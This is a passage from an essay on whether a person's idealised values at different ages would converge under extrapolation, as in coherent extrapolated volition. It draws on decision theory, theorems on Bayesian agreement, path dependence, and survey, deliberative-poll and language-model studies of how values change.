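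Learning looks like the safest kind of change, since extrapolation would give her younger self the same information anyway. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a principle that helps to tell learning from other changes. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, called it *Desire Reflection*:

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)].

Des₁(X) is how desirable a person finds X now, all things considered, and Des₂(X) is how desirable they will find it later. E₁ is the average they now expect, weighted by probability. So the principle requires people to want things now as much as they expect, on average, to want them later.

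Suppose that at 25 the woman gives a life of exploration 6 points. On her first expedition she will learn whether she can bear the isolation, and she thinks it equally likely that she will then give such a life 9 points or 3. The average is 6, so she satisfies the principle, even though she is bound to change her mind. If instead she is already sure that she will give it 3 points at 65, she violates the principle. She can't be waiting for information, because she already knows which way her view will move.

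The principle allows changes of taste. In a footnote, Arntzenius considers someone who prefers bananas today and knows they will prefer oranges tomorrow. They satisfy the principle as long as they already want an orange, not a banana, for tomorrow's lunch. The woman's tastes for concerts and silence can pass this test. Her ideal of never living comfortably fails it if she foresees losing that ideal, and so does the young Russian's socialism.

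Is such a person irrational? Arntzenius describes someone with a standing order for orange juice who would pay ten cents today to have coffee the day after tomorrow, and who knows that tomorrow they will pay ten cents to change it back. A merchant could take twenty cents from them and still leave them with juice. Arntzenius admits that they could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but still finds such a predictable reversal worrying. The nobleman would hardly accept that he is making the same mistake, since he isn't confused about what he wants and thinks his later self will be wrong.

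Arntzenius relies on a weaker principle, that new evidence should not by itself produce such violations. He defends it by imagining a friend who shares your values and initial beliefs but has learned something he isn't allowed to tell you. You should follow his advice, and for the same reason you should trust a future self who differs from you only in having more information. This is persuasive, but the woman at 65 may not be this kind of friend, because her values may also have changed. The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that the principle for desires follows from a similar principle for beliefs, provided the person suffers no "knocks on the head" and the later desire is a rational response to new information. The woman's earlier and later selves disagree about whether her later desires meet that condition.

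A violation of Desire Reflection can still serve as a warning sign. If the woman at 25 can predict which way her values will drift, something other than learning is probably causing the drift. But a change can satisfy Desire Reflection without being learning. A brain injury that was equally likely to raise or lower her love of adventure by the same amount would satisfy it, because the average of the two outcomes would equal her current level.

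The principle also compares the strength of desires at different times. Arntzenius takes no position on whether such comparisons make sense, and requires only that the equation be true on some permissible choice of scales. This makes the test easier to pass, but someone who now prefers X to Z and is certain that she will later prefer Z to X still fails it on every permissible choice.

A person's earlier and later selves can disagree about what to do even when learning is the only change between them, if they use the wrong method for making decisions. Arntzenius describes Mary, who can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected her to take only A, and otherwise it is empty. Under *evidential decision theory*, people choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. By that standard, A alone is worth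 $9 to Mary and both boxes are worth $2, so she chooses A. But once she sees what is in the boxes, taking both is worth $1 more, whatever she sees. She knows this in advance, and her values never change. Under *causal decision theory*, which judges an act only by what it would cause, she would choose both boxes before and after looking. Designers who want a person's ideal selves to agree therefore have to settle how those selves make decisions as well as what they know.

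### Why theorems about belief do not carry over

Learning is also where the mathematical results look most encouraging. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people with very different beliefs will come to make the same predictions if they see the same evidence for long enough. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture about the theorem, illustrates the effect with two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, but the effect is the same.)

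The theorem needs two conditions. Both people must see the same stream of evidence, and neither may rule out anything that the other thinks possible. Someone who is certain that the coin lands heads exactly half the time will not change their mind whatever the tosses show, so they will never agree with someone who is just as certain of another figure. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe how defenders of personal probabilities use such theorems to answer the complaint that these probabilities are subjective. The defenders say that people may start from different opinions, but the differences are temporary. Someone could argue the same about the woman's values, on the grounds that an AI could give both of her selves the same evidence and they would then end up wanting the same things.

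A person's choice depends on how likely they think each outcome is and how much they value it, but the theorem concerns only likelihood. Suppose both of the woman's ideal selves have studied every expedition ever mounted and agree that the one she is considering carries a 3% risk of death. The self at 25 thinks the risk is well worth taking, and the self at 65 does not. Their forecasts have merged completely, but they still disagree about value, which the theorem does not address.

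A value realist might reply that what matters is also a fact, so the selves can gather evidence about it and come to agree on that too. But even with ordinary facts, people can agree about the evidence and disagree about what lies behind it. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied two people who see the same endless series of signals about a hidden state of the world. If both know exactly how the signals depend on the state, they eventually agree about it. If they are even slightly unsure how to read the signals, they may never agree. For every standard model in which the two agree, Acemoglu and his colleagues constructed a version with arbitrarily little uncertainty in which both are nearly certain that a significant disagreement will last forever. The two people still come to agree about which signals to expect.

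One of their examples is a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites may look conclusive. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. How soon depends on how much they trusted the instruments at first, so two inspectors can draw opposite conclusions from the same readings.

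The woman's selves are in a similar position when they consider her contentment at 65. At 65 she takes it as evidence that a quiet life is good for her, but at 25 she thinks contentment is what people feel when they have given up, so the more content she will be, the worse that life looks to her. They disagree even though both can predict perfectly how she will feel at 80. To defend convergence, a realist would have to show that both selves interpret such evidence in the same way, or that something else would correct the one who misinterprets it.

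The disagreement does not always last. In one family of models, Acemoglu and colleagues found that it lasts when people treat very surprising signal patterns as merely rare, and vanishes when people treat such patterns as so improbable that they can almost be ignored. They also found that two people who end up disagreeing may first come very close to agreement for a long time. Early on, both draw much the same coarse conclusions from the signals. Later they draw finer ones, which can make their views diverge again. So if a designer ran two extrapolations for a while and saw them getting closer, that would not prove they would converge.

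### The order of learning

Extrapolation is *path-dependent* if its result depends on the order or manner in which a person encounters facts, arguments and experiences. In an example from online discussions of CEV, someone values a feeling of heat in the mouth and does not know that either high temperature or spice can cause it. When she finds out, she could go on to value hot food, spicy food, both or neither. None of these would be a mistake, because her old value did not distinguish between the two causes and so does not settle which she should value now.

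Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a principle for a simpler case. It imagines a species that values warmth and then discovers that heat is disordered kinetic energy. By default, learning what something consists of should not change whether one values it, so the species should go on valuing warmth. This is sensible when one familiar thing turns out to be one unfamiliar thing, but when it turns out to be two, going on as before could mean valuing either or both. For example, a person who likes heat in food might learn that spiciness and temperature are different things. She might ask which she would have come to value if she had known the difference as a child. This could settle the matter if her fondness came from her grandmother's chilli, but it may have come equally from chilli and hot soup.

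The order of her reflection can then decide its outcome. Suppose she gives temperature a weight of 0.55 and spice 0.45, and then takes two reasonable steps. She learns how varied spices are, which raises the weight she gives spice by half, and she simplifies her values by keeping only the stronger of the two. If she learns about spices first, spice rises to 0.675 and overtakes temperature, so she keeps only spice. If she simplifies first, spice drops to 0, and raising it by half later still gives 0, so she keeps only temperature.

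Ten arguments can be presented in more than three and a half million orders. An AI could sample many of these and act only on what the results had in common, which might be very little. It could also let her reopen earlier decisions, so that after learning about spices she could ask whether she had been right to drop them. Careful people do this to avoid giving too much weight to whatever they read first. It works only if repeated reopening leads to the same conclusions whatever the order, and it could instead produce the endless wandering described earlier.

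Freivogel's simulations contain only a mild form of path dependence. At each step the simulated agent compares every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, at once, so the order of arguments can't affect it. The same start leads to different results only when there are ties. The 23% of starts with several possible outcomes may therefore understate how much path dependence people would show, since people have to consider arguments in sequence.

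Path dependence also weakens the idea that learning is a safe kind of change. Over forty years, the woman learns things in one particular order. She may have nursed a dying parent at 40, before she thought seriously about what explorers achieve. In an extrapolation from 25, she could learn the same lessons in the opposite order. If order matters, E(25) and E(65) can differ even if all she did in between was learn true things and reason well about them.

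One could ask the woman how she wants such questions settled. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish, so it would first determine whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, and then what that volition recommends. The woman may have a definite answer about the taste for heat, and nobody else has a better claim to give one. But her answers may depend on her age when she is asked. At 25 she might tell the AI to leave out her liking for comfort, which she considers a weakness, and at 65 she might tell it to leave out the ambition that she now considers vanity.

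### Agreement that comes from the procedure

Agreement among the woman's ideal selves is evidence about her only if it comes from something in her, because a procedure can easily be designed to make anyone's ideal selves agree. The function F(v) = 0.7 does this in one round by giving everyone the value 0.7, whatever they started with. Yudkowsky's potted plant would be just as consistent, since its leaves wave the same way whether it replaces Fred at 25 or at 65.

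The first function in this section is less innocent than it looks. Another way to write it is

F(v) = v + 0.5(0.5 − v),

which moves her halfway to 0.5 in each round. Everything depends on where that 0.5 comes from. If it represents her lasting temperament, her selves agree because they share a nature, as Railton's account of informed wants would suggest. If it represents the designers' idea of a balanced life, the extrapolation has merely taught their view to both of her selves. One way to find out is to run the same procedure on people of very different temperaments. If they all end at 0.5, either the procedure has discovered something that is true for everyone or it has put the answer in, and the designers need a way to tell which.

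Freivogel's results show how strongly a procedure can influence the amount of agreement. The study repeated the simulations with other weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Starts that led to a single equilibrium | Pairs that reached the same equilibrium |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 78% | 31% |
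| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79% | 24% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% |

A single starting point led to a single equilibrium about equally often in every row. Two different starting points led to the same equilibrium more than twice as often in the top row, where the agents cared most about having a simple and powerful theory, as in the bottom row, where they put a high value on keeping their original commitments. Freivogel suggests that the demand for systematic theories produces agreement because it leaves fewer theories to choose from.

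This may be good news for a theory of justification, but in the woman's case it raises the question of who is demanding simplicity. At 25 she may want her values to follow from one or two principles, and at 65 she may be content to care about a dozen unrelated things. A procedure that gives simplicity a lot of weight will bring her two selves together partly by overriding the older one's values, while one that favours faithfulness will preserve more of what each self cares about but leave them further apart. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes these weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. If the woman chooses, her weights may differ between 25 and 65.

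A procedure can also erase a person gradually. Suppose extrapolation takes a hundred steps, each step preserves 97% of what she cares about, and she approves each one as it happens. Less than 5% of her original concerns will remain at the end. The result might be an enormous improvement, and people do outgrow most of what they wanted as children. But if both selves lose 95% of their concerns and then agree, the agreement may be between two copies of someone else rather than two versions of her. Her approval of each step does not settle this, because her self at 25 would not necessarily have trusted the self who approves the last step.

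### How close is close enough?

Suppose a defender has shown all this, except that the ideal selves still differ very slightly. They could still give an AI opposite instructions. Say the AI has one unit of effort to divide between discovery and friendship. A person's ideal self from age 25 gives discovery a weight of 0.51 and friendship 0.49, and her ideal self from 65 reverses these weights. If the value of a future is the weighted sum of the amounts of the two goods, the AI should put all its effort into discovery for the younger self and all of it into friendship for the older one.

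Yet little is at stake. By the standard of the younger self, a future with only discovery is worth 0.51 and a future with only friendship is worth 0.49, so she loses about 4% if the AI obeys the older self. The single-account claim counted two results as near enough if their differences would not change what the AI should do. In this case that is too strict. A better test is how much each self would lose, by her own standard, if the AI followed the other. (To express the loss as a percentage, we need a zero point, which here is a future with neither good.)

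The loss grows with the power of the AI. If the AI could shift the balance only between 60/40 and 40/60, the younger self would lose less than 1% when the AI obeyed the older one. Someone with an ordinary assistant might never notice a difference in weights that would shape her whole life under a stronger system.

For some values, a difference of the same size is disastrous. Suppose that the younger self needs at least a little variety in her life for anything else to be worth having. If y is the effort the AI puts into variety and x is the effort it puts into everything else, the value of a future to her might be

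x⁰·⁹⁸ × y⁰·⁰².

The best plan for her puts 2% of the effort into variety. If the AI follows an ideal self whose exponents are 0.99 and 0.01, it puts in 1%, and she loses only about 0.4%. If it follows one whose exponents are 1 and 0, it puts nothing into variety. Then y is 0, so the whole product is 0 and she loses everything, even though the weights differ by 0.02, as they did for discovery and friendship. A weaker AI would probably have left some variety in her life by accident, but a strong one removes it all because the effort is worth slightly more elsewhere.

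So even if a person's ideal selves agreed on 98% of what matters, the defender would have to check that, in the remaining 2%, no self entirely leaves out something that another cannot do without. The woman at 25 is a worrying case because she thinks comfort should not count at all, rather than just that it matters less than adventure.

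## Evidence on how values change over time and under reflection

The woman who despises comfort at 25 and welcomes it at 65 is hypothetical, and only surveys and experiments can show how often real people change as she does. No experiment has observed a person who knew everything relevant and had thought for as long as she needed. Researchers can compare what people say at different ages, and what they say before and after some hours of reading and discussion. A direct test of whether a person's values converge under reflection would have the same people reflect at 25 and again at 65, and check whether reflection narrowed the gap between their answers. Existing studies cover parts of this test.

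Stable answers are some evidence for convergence. If nothing relevant in a person's mind changes between 25 and 65, extrapolations from both ages have the same starting point and should reach the same result, however much reflection changes her views. But the same answer can have different causes. At 25, someone may say that adult children should take in their ageing parents without ever having thought about it. At 65, she may say the same because she has looked after her own. Reflection might change her first answer but not her second.

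Changes in people's answers are just as hard to interpret. A person may change her answer because she learned something, was tired, found the options nearly equal, or came to hold different ideals. Only the last suggests a conflict between her ideal selves, but a questionnaire doesn't show which reason applies.

### The same question a few days later

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how much people's answers change over a period too short for their values to change much. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

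On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Answers can vary even when the person hasn't changed. If someone is torn and picks patient A four times out of five, any two of her answers will differ about a third of the time.

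To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then split the participants at the median, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were, so about half had to count as unsteady on each measure.

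The 147 people who were steady on both measures came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, as did the 49 whose answers were steady but whose models shifted. This pattern looks most like learning, since making many choices may have taught people what they cared about, but the data also fit fatigue, since tired people simplify too. Another 55 people gave unsteady answers but relied on much the same facts throughout. The remaining 153 were unsteady on both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. People who took longer over the repeated pairs were also slightly less consistent. This fits poorly with the expectation that more thought settles people's views, although people probably also take longer when they are torn.

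The wavering made people's choices harder for AI models to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, models trained on a single session also tended to become less accurate over time.

These results don't show whether a person's ideal selves at different ages would agree. Two weeks is too short for the experiences that separate a 25-year-old from a 65-year-old, the choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't have to give reasons. An AI could also remove much of the noise by asking the same person on many different days.

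Other retests give a better idea of whether short-term changes come from reflection. When 288 people, mostly British, rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and rated them again about a week later, an average of 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. Of the 288, 241 rated the dilemmas a third time after another week. Those who had changed once were more likely to change again, which would be surprising if they had found a good reason the first time. Only 16% said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and their changes made up less than a fifth of the total. Such changes may not be limited to hard cases. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared dilemmas of this kind with the items on two moral questionnaires and found that people's judgments about all of them were similarly stable.

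This slightly favours agreement between ideal selves. If most short-term changes have no reason behind them, a person's answers on two occasions will differ more than her considered views do. But she may have no considered view on some of these questions. Extrapolation would then have to form one, and it might form different views from the same starting point.

### Lasting change over several years

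Sociologists have tried to separate passing changes from lasting ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels of American adults who answered the General Social Survey three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If a person's answers only wobble around a settled disposition, her first and second answers are equally good guides to her third. If she changed her mind for good after the first, the second is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey's equation for the expected third answer is

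E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁.

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the first two predict the third. The important number is φ, the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes were temporary or mistaken, we would expect about half of those people, or 129, to repeat their new answer the third time. 147 did, so there is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1% of the total.

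Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 survey items this way. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them, and for most of the others they estimated that less than 1% of people had made a lasting change. The main exceptions involved public events or habits that other people help to maintain. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in years when leading politicians of both parties came to support gay marriage. On 22 items, the amount of lasting change depended on age. Younger adults usually changed more, and on a few items, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of lasting change after age 30. But older people changed more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

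Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analyzed the same items again in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, treating each panel separately, which gave them 536 sets of answers. A model of settled dispositions fitted 71% of the sets better, a model of lasting change fitted 16% better, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items showed lasting change in every panel: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

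These findings suggest that extrapolations from different adult ages would often start from much the same attitudes, which makes the extrapolations more likely to agree. The findings don't show that the attitudes are well considered. Vaisey and Kiley think most of them formed before adulthood, so a person may hold them all her life without examining them.

Two features of the method make people look more settled than they may be. Errors in recording answers or understanding questions look just like temporary changes of mind, so they push φ towards 0.5. The method also leaves out any shift that everyone shares. If all respondents came to value comfort a little more over the four years, the constant α would absorb the change.

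Four years is also a small part of an adult life. Suppose a different 1% of people permanently change their minds on a question every two years. After forty years, 20% will have changed. If changes on different questions are independent, almost everyone will have changed on at least one of a few dozen such questions, and with a powerful AI even one difference can matter a great deal.

### Whole adult lives

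Longer surveys find more lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) combines six long-running panel studies from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. People kept changing in lasting ways throughout life, and the changes depended partly on what had happened to them before. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 items from seven surveys, also finds that change within a person is common but generally small.

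This evidence supports agreement between a person's younger and older selves much better than agreement between strangers. A woman's values at 65 will usually be closer to her own at 25 than to a random neighbour's. But reflection can widen small gaps, and these surveys don't show where it would. The further analysis also found less change among American college graduates than among other Americans. Perhaps education gets people to do some of their reflecting early, or perhaps graduates lead steadier lives.

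Most of these survey items concern politics, religion, family and social habits, and only indirectly measure how much a person values adventure or security. Psychologists have questionnaires for such basic values, but they often use them to compare different people. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a survey that asked 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 twenty questions about values such as creativity, fun and respect for authority. The researchers tested how well the answers predicted a person's age. A survey like this can show how today's 65-year-olds differ from today's 25-year-olds, but some of the difference may come from growing up in different decades. It can't show what any of the older people valued forty years ago, so it isn't evidence either way on whether one person's ideal selves agree.

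People think they have changed a good deal. In a study published in 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants described how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. The psychologists called this the *end of history illusion*, because people seemed to think they had already become the person they would remain.

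One criticism is that the two groups were different people, and that those looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The psychologists compared the remembered changes in personality with changes measured by a survey that had followed people for about ten years, and found that the two were similar in size. They did not make this comparison for values.

People can also report more change than they predicted without having been under any illusion. Suppose a woman rates adventure at 6 out of 10 and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 4 or at 8 in ten years. If she has to predict one number, 6 is reasonable, and her predicted change is zero. Ten years later she will truthfully report a change of 2. This cannot explain the whole effect, because people also underestimated how often things like their favourite music would change, and there they only had to say whether the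 favourite would stay the same.

If the illusion is real, it is a reason not to let the actual 25-year-old decide how much her later selves should count, because she probably expects them to be more like her than they will be. This objection doesn't apply to her ideal selves, who would know how much people change.

### What discussion does to disagreement

The *deliberative poll* is the nearest thing to a large experiment on reflection. Organisers survey a representative group, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Like an extrapolation, this gives people more information and time to think, but it lasts only hours or days.

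Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two such polls that Meta helped run. The first, in 2022, covered the governance of virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants. The organisers randomly assigned people either to take part or to a control group that only answered the two surveys. Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the answers. They also calculated a rank correlation between answers in the first and second surveys, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and close to 0 if the final order is unrelated to the first.

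| | 2022, discussion | 2022, control | 2023, discussion | 2023, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions on which disagreement grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |

Simply answering a second time brought people's answers slightly closer together on almost every question. Discussion and information brought them closer on some questions and moved them further apart on others. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers that found a similar split. About as many papers reported that deliberation increases polarisation as reported that it reduces it.

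The groups that held discussions had lower rank correlations, meaning that people's final views depended less on where they had started. Convergence under reflection would have this effect, but it would also reduce disagreement, which grew on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022. Something other than convergence must have lowered the correlations on those questions.

One possible explanation is who else happened to be in their group. Goyal and colleagues also studied a 2021 event where 617 participants from American colleges and universities met in 116 small groups. They scored what people said from 0 (opposed to a proposal) to 2 (in favour). Where the average score was one point higher, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale of 0 to 10. Even participants who had not spoken about the proposal moved by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger where speakers supported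 their views with examples. This part of the research had no control group, so opinions that were already shifting may have influenced what people said.

These polls count against the idea that more information and thought reliably remove disagreement. They also make path dependence more worrying, because the same person might have reached a different view in a different discussion group. They are weaker evidence about whether a person's views would converge if they started reflecting at different ages, since the polls compare different people, not one person at different ages.

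### Reflecting with an AI

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared two very different forms of reflection: talking to a chatbot and taking part in a deliberative poll. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six chatbots, either about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls or, in a control group, about travel. The policy conversations, which lasted about ten minutes on average, tended to move opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the full poll had, while the travel conversations did not.

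Disagreement shrank only in the original polls, where the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 10 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, although the difference from the control group could have been due to chance, and the party gap hardly changed. Perhaps people come to agree more partly because they have to listen to one another. This slightly favours Yudkowsky's wish to model people as growing up together, but it is a problem for the hope that each of a person's selves would reach the same view by reflecting separately.

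*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preparing for a discussion. In groups of three, 1,173 participants discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them questions without arguing for a side. Others wrote answers to similar questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions, according to a language model that scored them on qualities such as giving reasons and showing respect. People who had talked to the chatbot changed their opinions before the discussion, while people in the other groups changed theirs after it.

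Answering written questions alone and answering a chatbot's questions took the same time and covered the same topics, but opinions changed at different stages in the two. This suggests that "reflection" includes several different activities. It doesn't show whether people's views end up in the same place.

None of these results shows that the new opinions last. The deliberative polls measured opinions again when the event ended, and both chatbot experiments did so in the same session. Li and colleagues cite other research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But those beliefs are about facts, and a person can keep a corrected belief about facts while drifting back to her old priorities. The General Social Survey results give some reason to expect this, since most changes of opinion in that survey did not last.

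### Predicting people's later views

If a language model could predict what a person would think after forty years or after long reflection, researchers could compare those views with her current ones without waiting. Some recent systems do part of this. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes language models trained to predict how groups of people in China and the United States would answer the next round of a values survey, using earlier rounds and information about major events. A forecast can be accurate for a group even if it is wrong about most of the group's members, because their individual changes may cancel out.

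In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 individuals in a long-running German survey. The model was about three times as good as the best earlier methods at predicting which event would come next in a person's life and when. It can also fill in a possible path between someone's early life and a given late-life outcome. This could help an AI work out which older selves a 25-year-old might become. But the model predicts events, and an AI could know that she will probably have children without knowing what she will then think of the years she might have spent exploring.

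Simulating reflection itself has gone less well. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They had each of six language models play 498 real respondents, given each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real participants who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors went from 57.0% at the start to 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Among simulated participants, support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and all six models ended with a majority against.

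The simulated people also seemed to reflect more than they actually did. In Jang and colleagues' other experiments, on Korean environmental and family policy, between 35% and 50% of them changed sides while exchanging arguments. But in five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions when their members couldn't see one another's arguments.

On six of seven policy questions, groups of simulated people finished close together whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly divided. This seems to reflect the model's initial leaning rather than convergence. On most of the questions, the real population's view lay outside the range in which the groups finished, and the result lay on the side that most of the simulated people had favoured when first asked. If an AI extrapolated a woman's volition from age 25 and from age 65 by having a language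 model play both, it could likewise mistake the model's leaning for agreement between her two selves.

Jang and colleagues gave their models only a few facts about each person and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so a system with a detailed record of someone's life might do better. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what real people came to think after learning and reflecting for themselves.
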